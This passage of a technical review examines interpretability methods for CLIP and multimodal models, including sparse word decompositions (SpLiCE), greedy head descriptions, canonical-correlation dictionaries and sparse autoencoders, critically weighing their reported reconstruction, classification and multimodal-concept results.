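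The word lists can still be informative. For a COCO photograph of a sign, the list included the text on the sign. Other lists included "macro shot" and "blackandwhite bw", so CLIP also represents how a picture was taken. Averaging the codes over a class of images can expose quirks in a dataset. In CIFAR100, a collection of small labelled pictures, "bra" and "swimwear" were among the ten most common concepts for the class "woman". The only clothing words in the top 50 for "man" were "uniform", "tuxedo" and "apparel". Bhalla and colleagues looked through the 600 pictures of women and found at least 70 in which the women wore bikinis or underwear or were partly undressed.

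### Conditions for a sparse sum of words

Bhalla and colleagues also worked out when a decomposition like this should exist. They model an image or a caption as the product of a list of concept strengths, all non-negative, and a set of non-semantic factors, such as the camera's orientation or the choice between two synonyms. Four conditions are then sufficient:

1. Each image or text involves only a few concepts.
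2. CLIP's vectors depend on the concepts and ignore the non-semantic factors.
3. The vectors are linear in the concepts, so the vector for a dog in the snow is a weighted sum of one for "dog" and one for "snow".
4. An image and a text with the same concepts get the same vector.

The second and third conditions make an image's vector a sum of concept vectors, each multiplied by the strength of its concept. The first makes most of these strengths zero, and the fourth lets text vectors replace the concepts' image vectors. The formal proof also assumes that the embedding of a single word is the vector of its concept. Bhalla and colleagues don't claim that CLIP meets these conditions exactly; the modality gap, for example, violates the fourth.

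They regarded linearity as the critical condition and tested it by combining two inputs. For images, they placed one picture in the top left quarter of a blank image and another in the bottom right quarter, embedded the composite, and looked for the weighted sum of the two pictures' separate embeddings that best matched the composite's embedding. For text, they appended one caption to another.

| Inputs | Weight of first | Weight of second | Cosine with the joint vector |
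|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet images | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| CIFAR100 images | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.75 |
| MIT States images | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| COCO captions | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.88 |

The weights are close to a half, so the composite is roughly the average of its parts, though the fit is looser than the weights alone would indicate. A cosine of 0.76 leaves about 42 per cent of the joint vector's squared length outside the span of the two parts, and 0.88 leaves about 23 per cent. This is still much better than chance. If all pairs of images had a cosine of 0.3, the best combination of two unrelated pictures would reach a cosine of only about 0.37 with the joint vector. The test also uses whole pictures side by side, which is easier than the case SpLiCE depends on, where "striped", "wet" and "dog" all describe the same patch of an image.

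### Good accuracy from a poor reconstruction

To test how much information the word lists preserve, Bhalla and colleagues replaced each image's vector with its reconstruction from the list and repeated zero-shot classification. With lists of 20 to 35 words, accuracy stayed at 0.96 on STL10 and fell from 0.67 to 0.66 on SUN397, from 0.90 to 0.86 on Caltech101, and from 0.92 to 0.83 on VOC 2007.

The reconstructed vectors themselves were much less accurate. Their cosine similarity with the originals was often no higher than that of reconstructions from a dictionary of 15,000 random directions. A large random dictionary can reach a moderate cosine because it has so many directions to choose from. In 512 dimensions, the closest of 15,000 random directions typically has a cosine of about 0.18 with a given vector, but the sum of the closest 20 reaches about 0.55.

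Bhalla and colleagues also compared a third kind of dictionary, learned from COCO. They used FISTA, an iterative solver, to fit both D and the codes, with one dictionary of 15,000 atoms for images and another for captions. The word dictionary did clearly better than both the random and the learned ones on zero-shot classification. It also did better at retrieval between images and captions when the codes were very sparse. With more than 30 active atoms, the dictionary learned from images was slightly better at finding an image for a given caption.

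Part of the word dictionary's lead comes from using zero-shot classification as the test. This test represents each class by the text vector of its name, and a dictionary of common words contains many of those names or close synonyms. A learned atom might capture the look of a bicycle just as well without lying near the text vector for "bicycle".

Bhalla and colleagues also tested the design choices one at a time. Leaving out the centring worsened classification, reconstruction and the match between the chosen words and human captions. Allowing negative weights improved the cosine slightly, but the words matched the captions less well because many of those with negative weights named things not in the picture. Replacing the vocabulary with a concept list from earlier work, generated with a language model, made both classification and reconstruction much worse. The source of the common words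 mattered less. On CIFAR100, 10,000 words from COCO captions did almost exactly as well as 10,000 from LAION, while lists of 5,000 gave the same cosine but lower accuracy.

### Is the missing part meaningless?

Bhalla and colleagues believe that the reconstruction is poor because CLIP, contrary to their second condition, also encodes non-semantic "noise" that words cannot express and classification doesn't need. This explanation fits the results, but zero-shot accuracy cannot confirm it, because the classifier's decision depends only on the dot products with the class names. CIFAR100 has 100 classes and the space has 512 dimensions, so a vector can change in at least 412 dimensions without affecting which class scores highest. Semantic information, such as the number of dogs or the layout of a scene, could be lost in those dimensions without affecting accuracy.

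The lasso itself also discards meaningful content. At its solution, every chosen word has a dot product of exactly λ with the remainder, so the remainder always contains some of the concepts on the list. An unchosen word can have a dot product of up to λ. Rescaling the sum to length 1 makes up for the general shrinkage of the weights but does not bring back words that fell below the threshold. When Bhalla and colleagues allowed 512 active words, accuracy on CIFAR100, MIT States and ImageNet matched or slightly exceeded that of the original vectors, so sparsity caused at least some of the loss.

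More direct evidence comes from image retrieval. Li, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Latent Embeddings with Sparse Linear Concept Cones (SLiCC)*, searched for images that share a label with a query image, once with the original CLIP vectors and once with SpLiCE reconstructions. A broad label might be "animal" and a fine one "dog". The scores are mean average precision over the first 20 results, which is 1 when all of them are relevant. These are the results for ViT-L/14:

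| Images | Broad label, original | Broad label, SpLiCE | Fine label, original | Fine label, SpLiCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 0.794 | 0.747 | 0.694 | 0.659 |
| PASCAL VOC 2012 | 0.851 | 0.794 | 0.784 | 0.783 |
| MIRFlickr25K | 0.714 | 0.665 | 0.680 | 0.591 |
| Composites of CIFAR100 pictures | 0.601 | 0.498 | 0.450 | 0.358 |
| Pairs of handwritten digits | 0.883 | 0.417 | – | – |

The reconstruction did worse in every comparison, although the difference was negligible on fine labels in PASCAL VOC. This suggests that it lost more than noise, since losing only noise should have left retrieval by content the same or improved it. The loss was largest on the digits, and which digits a picture contains is plainly part of its meaning.

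SpLiCE also loses classification accuracy when the classes are harder. *SCoCCA* (Gordon, Levi and Gilboa, 2026) reports a zero-shot accuracy of 0.48 for SpLiCE with ViT-L/14 on 500 ImageNet classes, compared with 0.75 for the original vectors, even with the class names added to SpLiCE's vocabulary. The exact gap depends on the penalty, but it is too large to be noise. Some of what SpLiCE leaves out may well be non-semantic, but a substantial part is ordinary content that the vocabulary lacks or the penalty removes.

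### Editing an image through its words

Named atoms make it easy to try removing a concept. Bhalla and colleagues tried this on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, by setting the weights of "glasses" and "eyewear" to zero. They then tested whether a classifier could still detect glasses and whether it could still predict gender.

| Vectors and classifier | Gender | Glasses |
|---|---|---|
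| Original CLIP, zero-shot | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| SpLiCE, zero-shot | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| SpLiCE without glasses, zero-shot | 0.96 | 0.69 |
| SpLiCE, trained linear classifier | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| SpLiCE without glasses, trained linear classifier | 0.85 | 0.59 |

In the zero-shot test, accuracy on glasses fell by 19 percentage points and accuracy on gender by only one, so the edit is quite selective. But it was applied to the reconstruction, which omits the remainder of CLIP's vector, and that remainder may also contain information about glasses. Keeping the remainder would require subtracting the atom from the original vector, and this experiment doesn't test how well that works.

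A second edit used Waterbirds, a dataset of water birds and land birds on backgrounds that often mislead classifiers. After Bhalla and colleagues removed the words "bamboo", "forest", "hiking" and "rainforest", and phrases containing "forest", a linear classifier's accuracy on water birds in front of land rose from 0.48 to 0.60. Its accuracy on land birds in front of land fell only from 0.98 to 0.97.

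### Choosing descriptions greedily

Another way to keep the explanation short is to pick texts one at a time. TextSpan, introduced in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023), does this for CLIP's attention heads, the parallel units that make up each attention block. The final image vector is a sum of contributions from the layers, and each attention block's contribution is a sum over its heads. Gandelsman and colleagues found that the last four attention layers supply most of what matters for classification, so they described the 64 heads in those layers of ViT-L/14.

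TextSpan chooses from 3,498 image descriptions written by ChatGPT. For each head, it computes the dot product of every description with the head's outputs on many images. It selects the description whose dot products vary most across the images, removes that description's direction from both the outputs and the remaining descriptions, and repeats. This produces a list of descriptions for each head, whereas SpLiCE produces a list for each image. Some heads specialised. The top descriptions for one were all colours or tones, and those for another mostly concerned the number of people or objects.

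With 60 descriptions per head and all other contributions replaced by their averages, ImageNet accuracy was 72.77 per cent, compared with 75.25 per cent for the full model. As with SpLiCE, this measures only the information needed for zero-shot classification. Removing the heads that specialise in locations raised accuracy on the worst-affected group in Waterbirds from 47.7 to 72.9 per cent, while the best of five random removals reached 57.7 per cent. Not every head had a clear role, and the method does not measure a head's indirect effects through later layers. *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models* (2024) extended TextSpan to several CLIP models and used ChatGPT to label the property shared by a head's descriptions. By its measure of entanglement, larger models were less entangled than smaller ones.

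Orthogonal matching pursuit, a greedy algorithm from signal processing, decomposes one vector at a time. It picks the atom that best matches what remains of the vector, refits the weights of all atoms chosen so far, and repeats with the new remainder. In 2023 Chattopadhyay and colleagues applied it to CLIP's image vectors, with a separate list of concepts for each classification task. According to Bhalla and colleagues, matching pursuit can give concepts negative weights, which makes the explanations harder to read. In their user study, people saw 20 correctly classified ImageNet images with each method's six most important concepts, and rated SpLiCE's concepts as more relevant to the image and more informative than those from matching pursuit.

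*From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen et al., 2026) adapts the pursuit to CLIP's weights, so the method needs no images. For each head, it takes the matrix that determines what the head adds to the residual stream, splits it into its main output directions, and writes each direction as a non-negative sum of a few concepts from ConceptNet, a public database of everyday concepts. For one direction, the concepts were "pink red", "red telephone", "red and white factors", "scarlet reds" and "red background".

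They compared three ways of choosing the concepts. Taking those most similar to the direction gave coherent lists but poor reconstructions, which hardly improved with longer lists. Non-negative matching pursuit reconstructed well, but its concepts often had little to do with one another. Their variant, COMP, also favors candidates that resemble the concepts already on the list, and its results fell between those of the other two. A language model judged the coherence of the lists. Because COMP selects for similarity among concepts, a high rating partly reflects the selection method and doesn't show that the direction has a single meaning.

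An independent test of the descriptions is to use them to choose which parts of the model to remove. On Waterbirds, Gentile and colleagues raised worst-group accuracy from 47.9 to 70.6 per cent by removing directions described by background concepts. Removing whole heads chosen using TextSpan's descriptions gave 68.0 per cent in the same set-up.

None of these greedy methods reconstructs the vectors exactly. Gentile and colleagues could not fully reproduce every direction even with 50 concepts, and they also suggested that non-semantic information was the likely reason. Their evidence was that zero-shot accuracy barely changed, which has the same weakness as the evidence for SpLiCE.

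### Aligning images and text more closely

SCoCCA, by Gordon and colleagues, goes further than centring to reduce the modality gap. It uses canonical correlation analysis, a statistical technique from the 1930s, which first centres the image vectors and the text vectors and rescales each set so that all directions have equal variance and are uncorrelated. It then finds the pair of directions, one for images and one for text, along which matching images and texts correlate most strongly, followed by the next pair, and so on. This step has an exact solution, so it needs no iterative training. Gordon and colleagues show that, on vectors rescaled in this way, the technique maximises the same quantity as the part of CLIP's training objective that draws matching pairs together.

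The image-side directions, mapped back into CLIP's space, become the atoms. Unlike SpLiCE's atoms, they are not word vectors, so they have to be named in a separate grounding step. Gordon and colleagues matched 500 atoms one to one with 500 ImageNet classes, using the average vector of each class's labelled images. They then solved a lasso problem to find each new image's code, this time allowing negative weights.

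They compared SCoCCA with SpLiCE and several dictionaries built from images alone. Varimax applies PCA and then rotates the axes so that each image depends strongly on only a few of them. To use NMF, they added a constant that made all the vectors non-negative. The results for ViT-L/14 were:

| Measure | SCoCCA | SpLiCE | Varimax | K-means | NMF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot accuracy (original: 0.75) | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.12 |
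| Cosine with the original vector | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Relative squared error | 0.04 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| Fall in a class's probability after removing its atom | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| Rise in another class's probability after moving the weight to its atom | 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.75 | −0.09 | 0.02 |
| Share of energy in the ten strongest atoms | 0.30 | 0.89 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
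| Hoyer sparsity (1 = a single active atom) | 0.38 | 0.88 | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.13 |

SCoCCA reconstructs embeddings almost perfectly, but its codes are much denser than SpLiCE's, so this is not evidence that it found better concepts. It classified best with about 250 of its 500 atoms active per image, while SpLiCE usually uses 5 to 20 words. On ViT-B/32, its reconstructions had a cosine similarity of 1.00 with the original embeddings, which is unsurprising because 500 nearly orthogonal atoms span almost all of the 512 dimensions. A fair comparison would use the same number of active atoms for both methods.

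The editing results also favour a dictionary with one atom per class. If SpLiCE's vocabulary contains "beagle", "hound" and "puppy", removing "beagle" leaves the other two in place, and the classifier may still recognise the dog. Varimax came close to SCoCCA on the removal test without using any text, so alignment with text explains only part of SCoCCA's advantage over SpLiCE. K-means, with its single cluster centre, also beat SpLiCE on accuracy and reconstruction, but it had the advantage of being fitted to ImageNet images, whereas SpLiCE's vocabulary is general. NMF's poor results are consistent with the known drawback of adding a constant.

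SLiCC, from Li and colleagues, replaces the fixed vocabulary with atoms learned from labelled images. Each label gets several atoms, usually between 5 and 20, which can be active only in images with that label. All non-negative combinations of a label's atoms form a cone. If one projects the embedding of a photograph of a dog in a street onto the "animal" cone, a search with the result should find similar animals regardless of the street.

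On COCO with ViT-L/14, this raised the retrieval score from 0.794 to 0.950 for broad labels and from 0.694 to 0.785 for fine labels, although the method was given only the broad labels. Computing the codes with a small trained encoder instead of a solver gave 0.975 and 0.810. When Li and colleagues grouped SpLiCE's words by label and searched with one group, the scores were 0.681 and 0.564. That comparison favours SLiCC because it was trained on 20,000 labelled COCO images. When CLIP assigned the labels, the solver version scored 0.888 for broad labels and 0.693 for fine ones, so the gain on fine labels disappeared.

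### What a fixed vocabulary cannot express

SpLiCE can only find concepts that are in its vocabulary. Many ImageNet classes are species or breeds, such as "red-breasted merganser" and "American Staffordshire terrier", whose names are too long or too rare for a vocabulary of common words and two-word phrases. Adding the class names improved accuracy considerably, but this requires knowing in advance what the images show. Sometimes a combination of words is enough, as when SpLiCE described curly-coated retrievers as "poodle", "retriever dog" and "black dog", which is accurate for a black retriever with a poodle's coat. It would be difficult to tell from such a list whether CLIP has a separate direction for the breed or represents it as this combination. A learned dictionary could contain an atom for the breed even if nobody knew what to call it.

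The vocabulary also depends on its source, LAION's web captions. Bhalla and colleagues acknowledge that word frequency in these captions may not match the concepts that are important in CLIP. For ImageNet's kimono class, "doll" was the seventh most common concept, although all the pictures showed real people. They suggest that this reflects a bias in CLIP or in the captions it was trained on. But "doll" may also have been the nearest available word for something else, and the word list alone cannot rule this out.

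Finally, SpLiCE needs a space that images and text share, which rules out the residual stream of a large multimodal model and the vectors of an image encoder trained without text. SLiCC doesn't need a shared space because its atoms come from labelled images, and it also improved retrieval with DINOv2, a self-supervised image encoder. To use SpLiCE on vectors that don't share a space with text, researchers must first align those vectors with text. In *What's in an Earth Embedding?*, Betti, Ricke and colleagues (2026) did this for models that turn geographic coordinates into vectors, except GeoCLIP, which already shared a space with CLIP's text encoder. They fine-tuned a text encoder on 10.5 million captioned satellite images and used 2,000 common nouns from the captions as the vocabulary.

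With about 8 to 15 words per location, the average cosine similarity between the reconstruction and the original vector was between 0.30 and 0.46. The words made sense for some places and models, such as "tundra" for Siberia with GeoCLIP, but other top words for the same region had nothing to do with geography. When a word list is poor, the cause may be the location model, the vocabulary or the newly trained text encoder, and the sparse code doesn't show which.

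## Sparse autoencoders trained on vision-language models

A sparse autoencoder learns a single dictionary of atoms from the model's vectors for all kinds of images and texts, whereas SpLiCE uses a fixed vocabulary and CoX-LMM learns a new dictionary for every word. The design comes from research on language models. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) traces its use from small models in 2023 to Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 in 2024. The versions for vision-language models use the same equations.

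### Encoder, decoder and loss

For a vector x, a basic SAE computes

a = E(x − b) + c

z = ReLU(a)

x̂ = Dz + b

The encoder matrix E has one row per atom, so a contains one number per atom. The SAE subtracts the offset b at the start and adds it back at the end, which works much like the centring in SpLiCE. The bias c raises or lowers each atom's number separately. ReLU then makes the weights non-negative, as in Semi-NMF. The decoder is the dictionary D, and x̂ is the reconstruction.

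Training adjusts E, D, b and c together by gradient descent to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

This objective is the same as CoX-LMM's, including the L1 penalty on the sum of the weights, except that the codes come from E and c instead of a solver. As before, the penalty works only if the atoms have a limited length.

### How the variants enforce sparsity

The earlier toy example shows how the variants differ. Suppose that for x = (3, 4, 2) the encoder gives 5 for "sled dog", 2 for "child", 0.4 for "snow" and 0.3 for "dog". The sparsest exact code has only the 5 and the 2. ReLU alone would keep all four numbers. Under the L1 penalty, training might lower every bias by 0.5, which removes "snow" and "dog" but also reduces the other weights to 4.5 and 1.5. The lasso causes the same shrinkage.

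TopK SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the K largest numbers, where K is distinct from k, the number of atoms. With K = 2, the code is exactly 5 and 2. But K is the same for every vector, so a picture of only a child would still get a second atom if any other number were positive. BatchTopK instead chooses the largest numbers across a whole batch, so a crowded scene can have more than K active atoms and a plain one fewer.

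JumpReLU gives each atom a learned threshold. Numbers below the threshold become zero, and numbers above it stay unchanged. With a threshold of 0.5, the code is again 5 and 2, without a fixed K. JumpReLU SAEs penalise L0 itself, so a large weight adds no more to the penalty than a small one.

Matryoshka SAEs, named after the nested Russian dolls, reconstruct each vector several times at different levels of detail. Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, do this with several values of K, and minimise the weighted sum

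α₁‖x − x̂₁‖² + α₂‖x − x̂₂‖² + …

where x̂₁ uses the K₁ largest weights, x̂₂ the K₂ largest, and so on. In the toy example, K = 1 gives 5 × "sled dog", with a squared error of 4, and K = 2 gives an exact reconstruction. Training therefore pushes the strongest atoms to account for as much as possible by themselves. After training, Zaigrajew and colleagues remove the limit and keep every positive weight. They tested equal values of α ("uniform weighting") and larger values for small K ("reverse weighting").

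*SAE++* describes another design with the same name, in which the levels are fixed groups of atoms. The first group must reconstruct the vector alone, then the first and second together, and so on. An atom in the first group is always coarse. In Zaigrajew and colleagues' version, an atom can be among the strongest for one picture and a minor detail in another, so the levels rank atoms within each picture but don't show which concepts include others.

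### Where researchers attach them

Some SAEs are trained on CLIP's final embeddings. Zaigrajew and colleagues used CLIP ViT-L/14, which represents each image or caption as a vector of 768 numbers. Others are trained on activations inside CLIP's image encoder. The Prisma project trained SAEs on each layer of a CLIP vision transformer.

SAEs for large multimodal models are mainly trained on activations from either the image encoder or the language model. *SAE++* does both, using the image encoders of Qwen3-VL-4B (block 23) and Gemma-3-4B (layer 26) and a late layer of the language model in LLaVA-1.5-13B (layer 39). The choice limits which concepts the SAE can learn. Text never passes through the image encoder, so an SAE trained there can only have visual atoms. In the language model, image patches and words share one residual stream, so one atom can respond to both.

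Zhang, Shen and colleagues used this position in *Large Multi-modal Models Can Interpret Features in Large Multi-modal Models* (2024). Their SAE is at layer 24 of LLaVA-NeXT-8B, has 131,072 atoms and keeps 256 of them for each token. In *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (2026), Liao, Yang and Wei trained SAEs of similar size at four layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Each has 114,688 atoms, 32 for each of the vector's 3,584 dimensions, and also keeps 256 per token.

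### Training data and dead atoms

CLIP's final embeddings take the least compute to work with. Zaigrajew and colleagues trained SAEs on CC3M, about three million captioned web images, with 8, 16 or 32 atoms per dimension (6,144, 12,288 or 24,576 atoms). Most runs made 30 passes through the data on one graphics card. Inside a language model, every token supplies a vector, so there are far more vectors to train on. Shu and colleagues report that Google DeepMind used 4 billion tokens for text SAEs with about 16,000 atoms and 16 billion for SAEs with a million. Researchers also usually train a separate SAE for each layer.

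Some atoms in such a dictionary may be dead, meaning that their weight is zero for every input. When ReLU or TopK sets an atom's weight to zero, a small change to that atom's encoder row doesn't affect the reconstruction, so the row gets no gradient. If an unlucky starting point or a large training step leaves an atom below the cut-off for all inputs, the basic loss provides no gradient to reactivate it. TopK makes dead atoms more likely because an atom's encoder output must be both positive and among the k largest.

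A common precaution against inactive atoms is to start with matching encoder and decoder weights, so that each atom initially responds to vectors that point in its direction. Liao and colleagues also used an auxiliary loss that gives inactive atoms a gradient by using them to produce a separate reconstruction. Matryoshka training has a similar effect, because an atom that is not selected at K = 64 can still learn at a larger K.

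### What Matryoshka SAEs achieved on CLIP

Zaigrajew and colleagues report sparsity as the share of weights that are zero. The table instead gives the average number of active atoms, calculated from that share. Its figures are for the dictionary of 6,144 atoms. Reconstruction was measured on ImageNet, and dead atoms were counted during training. A perfect reconstruction has an explained variance of 100 per cent.

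| SAE | Weights equal to zero | Active atoms | Explained variance | Dead atoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, λ = 0.03 | 92.0% | 490 | 81.5% | 0 |
| ReLU, λ = 0.003 | 64.9% | 2,160 | 99.6% | 0 |
| TopK, K = 64 | 95.0% | 310 | 82.8% | 335 (5.5%) |
| TopK, K = 256 | 90.0% | 610 | 98.9% | 296 (4.8%) |
| Matryoshka, reverse weighting | 82.9% | 1,050 | 99.3% | 4 (0.1%) |
| Matryoshka, uniform weighting | 74.8% | 1,550 | 99.8% | 22 (0.4%) |

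The Matryoshka versions had fewer dead atoms than the TopK versions, and the gap grew with the size of the dictionary. With 24,576 atoms, between 23 and 38 per cent were dead in the TopK versions and less than 1 per cent in both Matryoshka versions. Matryoshka's one weaker result was 4 per cent, for uniform weighting with 12,288 atoms. ReLU had no dead atoms at any size.

The percentages of zeros make the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction look better than it is. A code with 1,050 non-zero weights is longer than the 768-number vector it describes, so an almost perfect reconstruction is not very surprising. The share of zeros also rises simply because the dictionary grows. With reverse weighting, it rose from 82.9 to 92.7 per cent between the smallest and the largest dictionary, while the number of active atoms rose from about 1,050 to 1,790. SpLiCE's lists of 5 to 20 words are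 far sparser, but they reconstruct the vector much less well.

The TopK rows also need some caution. A code with at most 64 active atoms out of 6,144 has at least 98.9 per cent zeros, not 95, and all 335 atoms that were dead in training became active on ImageNet. Removing the limit K during the test would explain both, but it would also mean that TopK was tested under conditions it was not trained for. A fairer test by Zaigrajew and colleagues kept only the strongest atoms of each image and gradually increased their number. The TopK SAE with K = 32 reconstructed slightly better than the Matryoshka SAE when very few atoms were allowed, but it soon stopped improving and the Matryoshka SAE overtook it.

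### Naming the atoms

As with CoX-LMM, the simplest way to name an atom is to look at the inputs that give it the largest weight, which for an SAE can be images or passages of text. For images, researchers usually also mask the patches where the atom is inactive, so that an atom for hats isn't named "man in a suit".

*Discover-then-Name* (Rao et al., 2024) introduced a way to name the atoms of an SAE trained on CLIP embeddings automatically. These atoms lie in the space that CLIP uses for both images and text, so each atom can be compared with the text embeddings of a long word list and named after the closest word. Zaigrajew and colleagues adopted this method. One of their atoms has a cosine similarity of 0.59 with "smile", and the images and captions that activate it most strongly are full of smiling people. Other atoms represent groups of three, lights in darkness, Ireland and Germany.

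Each atom is named after the closest word in a word list. Some word is always closest, even when the match is poor, so the names need to be checked. In the reverse-weighted SAE, 140 of the 6,144 atoms (about 2 per cent) had names that passed the check. The TopK SAE with K = 64 had 238 valid names, despite its worse reconstruction. An atom without a valid name may still represent something that is missing from the word list or that no single word describes.

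The residual stream of a large multimodal model has no shared text space. CoX-LMM describes an atom by multiplying it by the unembedding matrix, but most work on these models has another model write the description. Zhang and colleagues showed LLaVA-72B the five images that most strongly activated each atom, with inactive patches blacked out, and asked it for the common concept.

Lanza, Lee and Wermter (2026) argue in *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* that the black masks remove too much context. They used the same SAE and describing model, but added each image's question and answer. To test the descriptions, they used CLIP to rank all of them by how well they matched each atom's images. The atom's own description ranked in the top five for 79 per cent of atoms, compared with 31 per cent for Zhang and colleagues' method.

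Much of this gain seems to come from leaving difficult atoms undescribed. Among the first 5,000 atoms, Zhang and colleagues' method produced 1,391 visual concepts, whereas Lanza and colleagues ended up with 602 visual or multimodal ones. If the percentages refer to these totals, the two methods produced similar numbers of successful descriptions, about 480 and 430. A shorter list also makes it easier for a description to rank near the top.

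Liao and colleagues split the task between two models. One describes each masked image separately, and the other, working only with text, looks for what the descriptions have in common. At layer 5, this produced a summary for 98.8 per cent of atoms, compared with 66.4 per cent when a single model did everything at once. These rates don't measure whether the summaries were right, and the instructions allowed the second model to ignore up to two descriptions that didn't fit. For an atom whose images showed Big Ben, the single model found no common characteristic, while the two-step method returned "tall ornate clock tower with pointed spire".

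### Grouping atoms into broader concepts

A dictionary of 100,000 atoms is hard to survey, and *SAE++* tries to organise it. Its main idea is to train a second SAE on the atoms of the first, which is possible because each atom is itself a vector in the model's space. For example, the first-level atoms "truck" and "jeep" may both get their largest weight from the same second-level atom, which then stands for "vehicle". The two SAEs train together, and the total loss is the first SAE's loss on the model's vectors plus a multiple of the second SAE's loss on the atoms. The second SAE's loss therefore also influences which atoms the first SAE learns.

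To measure how coherent a group is, the method gives each first-level atom an average of the image embeddings that activate it, and computes the mean cosine similarity between all pairs in the group. This adapts the monosemanticity score, which applies to single atoms. The averages over all groups were:

| Model | Images | Matryoshka | *SAE++* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | ImageNet | 0.584 | 0.778 |
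| Qwen3-VL | COCO | 0.461 | 0.980 |
| Gemma 3 | ImageNet | 0.687 | 0.775 |
| Gemma 3 | COCO | 0.702 | 0.891 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | ImageNet | 0.747 | 0.896 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | COCO | 0.811 | 0.941 |

*SAE++* also scored highest on the other two datasets, one of colours and one of plants and animals, although it barely beat Matryoshka on colours. The score doesn't reward broad groups, since two nearly identical atoms form a group that scores close to 1 even if they carry no information about a wider category.

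Ordinary clustering seems to provide much of the benefit. On ImageNet with Qwen3-VL, hierarchical clustering of the first-level atoms after training scored 0.703, compared with 0.778 for the full method and 0.584 for Matryoshka. Steering with whole groups changed the model's descriptions more reliably than steering with single atoms.

### Do images and words share atoms?

Papadimitriou and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on CLIP's image and text embeddings together and found that most atoms responded to only one modality. Shared atoms, such as one that stands for both a dog in a photograph and the word "dog", are one attraction of training on both modalities, but they were rare. This may be because image and text embeddings form two separate groups (the modality gap), which separate atoms can reconstruct more efficiently than shared ones.

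Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem in *Sparse CLIP* by building sparsity into CLIP itself. They trained a new CLIP model with 55,296 output dimensions and a ReLU at the end of each encoder. They used only CLIP's usual objective, with no decoder or reconstruction. Earlier theoretical work had shown that this kind of training with non-negative outputs is equivalent to NMF, so the method also has roots in classical factorisation.

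After 1 per cent of the training, most of the resulting dimensions already responded to both images and text. Accuracy on ImageNet was 77.1 per cent, compared with 78.0 for an ordinary CLIP trained on the same data, and retrieval between images and captions was somewhat worse. A sparse code can therefore contain shared concepts, but because this result comes from a new model, it doesn't show whether the original CLIP has such concepts and SAEs miss them.

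Two projects from 2025 train sparse autoencoders on large multimodal models. According to *SAE++*, VL-SAE maps image and text representations to a single set of concepts to improve their alignment, while SAE-V uses concepts that link the modalities to select better training data.

Liao and colleagues tried to make shared atoms more consistent. An SAE treats each patch separately, so an atom for a park bench may also respond to scattered patches of grass. Their structured SAE first divides each image into 20 regions, grouping patches that are close together and attend to each other in the model. It then adds one penalty that discourages an atom from being active in several regions and another that encourages the patches within a region to use the same few atoms.

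This reduced the number of active atoms from 256 to between 180 and 215, while explained variance stayed above 99 per cent. At layer 15, the average overlap between an atom's active patches and the best-matching region rose from 0.516 to 0.594. The test regions came from the same grouping method used in training, so some improvement was to be expected.

For agreement between modalities, Liao and colleagues summarised each atom's top images and top captions separately. They called an atom multimodal if it had both summaries, and consistent if a language model saw any relation between the two. Consistency rose at every layer, but the share of multimodal atoms fell. Multiplying the two gives the share of all described atoms that are both:

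| Layer | Multimodal, standard → structured | Consistent among these | Consistent among all described atoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% → 72% | 29% → 34% | 23% → 24% |
| 10 | 77% → 48% | 33% → 37% | 25% → 18% |
| 15 | 68% → 40% | 32% → 35% | 22% → 14% |
| 20 | 66% → 55% | 31% → 32% | 20% → 18% |

At three of the four layers, the structured SAE has fewer atoms with a shared concept than the standard SAE. Its remaining multimodal atoms are cleaner, but many others have become purely visual, which is unsurprising because both penalties apply only to image patches.

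An atom's image and text summaries may describe different concepts. One atom in the structured SAE responded to pug faces in images and to the word "umpire" in text. Another responded to city skylines in images and to descriptions of Pomeranians in text.

### Why the count of 19 multimodal concepts is so low

Lanza and colleagues set a much stricter condition for counting an atom as multimodal. For each atom in the LLaVA-NeXT SAE, they took the five samples with the highest average weight over the 576 image patches, and separately the five with the highest average weight over the words of the question and answer. They used LLaVA-72B to describe what each set had in common, or to flag that it had no common concept. An atom counted as multimodal only if the two descriptions had a cosine similarity above 0.8 both when embedded with CLIP and when embedded with ALIGN, a similar model. If the descriptions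 were less similar, they assigned the atom to the modality whose description fitted its samples better.

Of the first 1,000 atoms, 639 were textual, 85 visual and 19 multimodal, and the remaining 257 had no usable description. The first 5,000 included 2,291 textual, 470 visual and 132 multimodal atoms.

The number of atoms counted as multimodal depends heavily on the threshold. Only 249 of the 5,000 atoms had a description in both modalities. Of these, 223 would have counted as multimodal with a threshold of 0.7, but only 23 with a threshold of 0.9. The count also depends on the samples. When Lanza and colleagues repeated the analysis of the first 1,000 atoms of the same SAE with questions about COCO images, the multimodal count fell from 19 to 9.

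A "textual" atom can also be related to the picture. One such atom stands for black-and-white photography. It responds to the words "black and white" in answers about old photographs, after the language model has processed the image.

In CoX-LMM, by contrast, every atom has both images and words because of how the method labels atoms. It picks the five images with the largest weights, which always exist, and the top-scoring words, which nearly always exist. Even a random direction would receive both, so their presence is not a finding about the model.

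The two methods also choose words differently. Lanza and colleagues use the words at which an atom is active, while CoX-LMM uses the words an atom makes more likely as the next output, so an atom could do well on one method and badly on the other.

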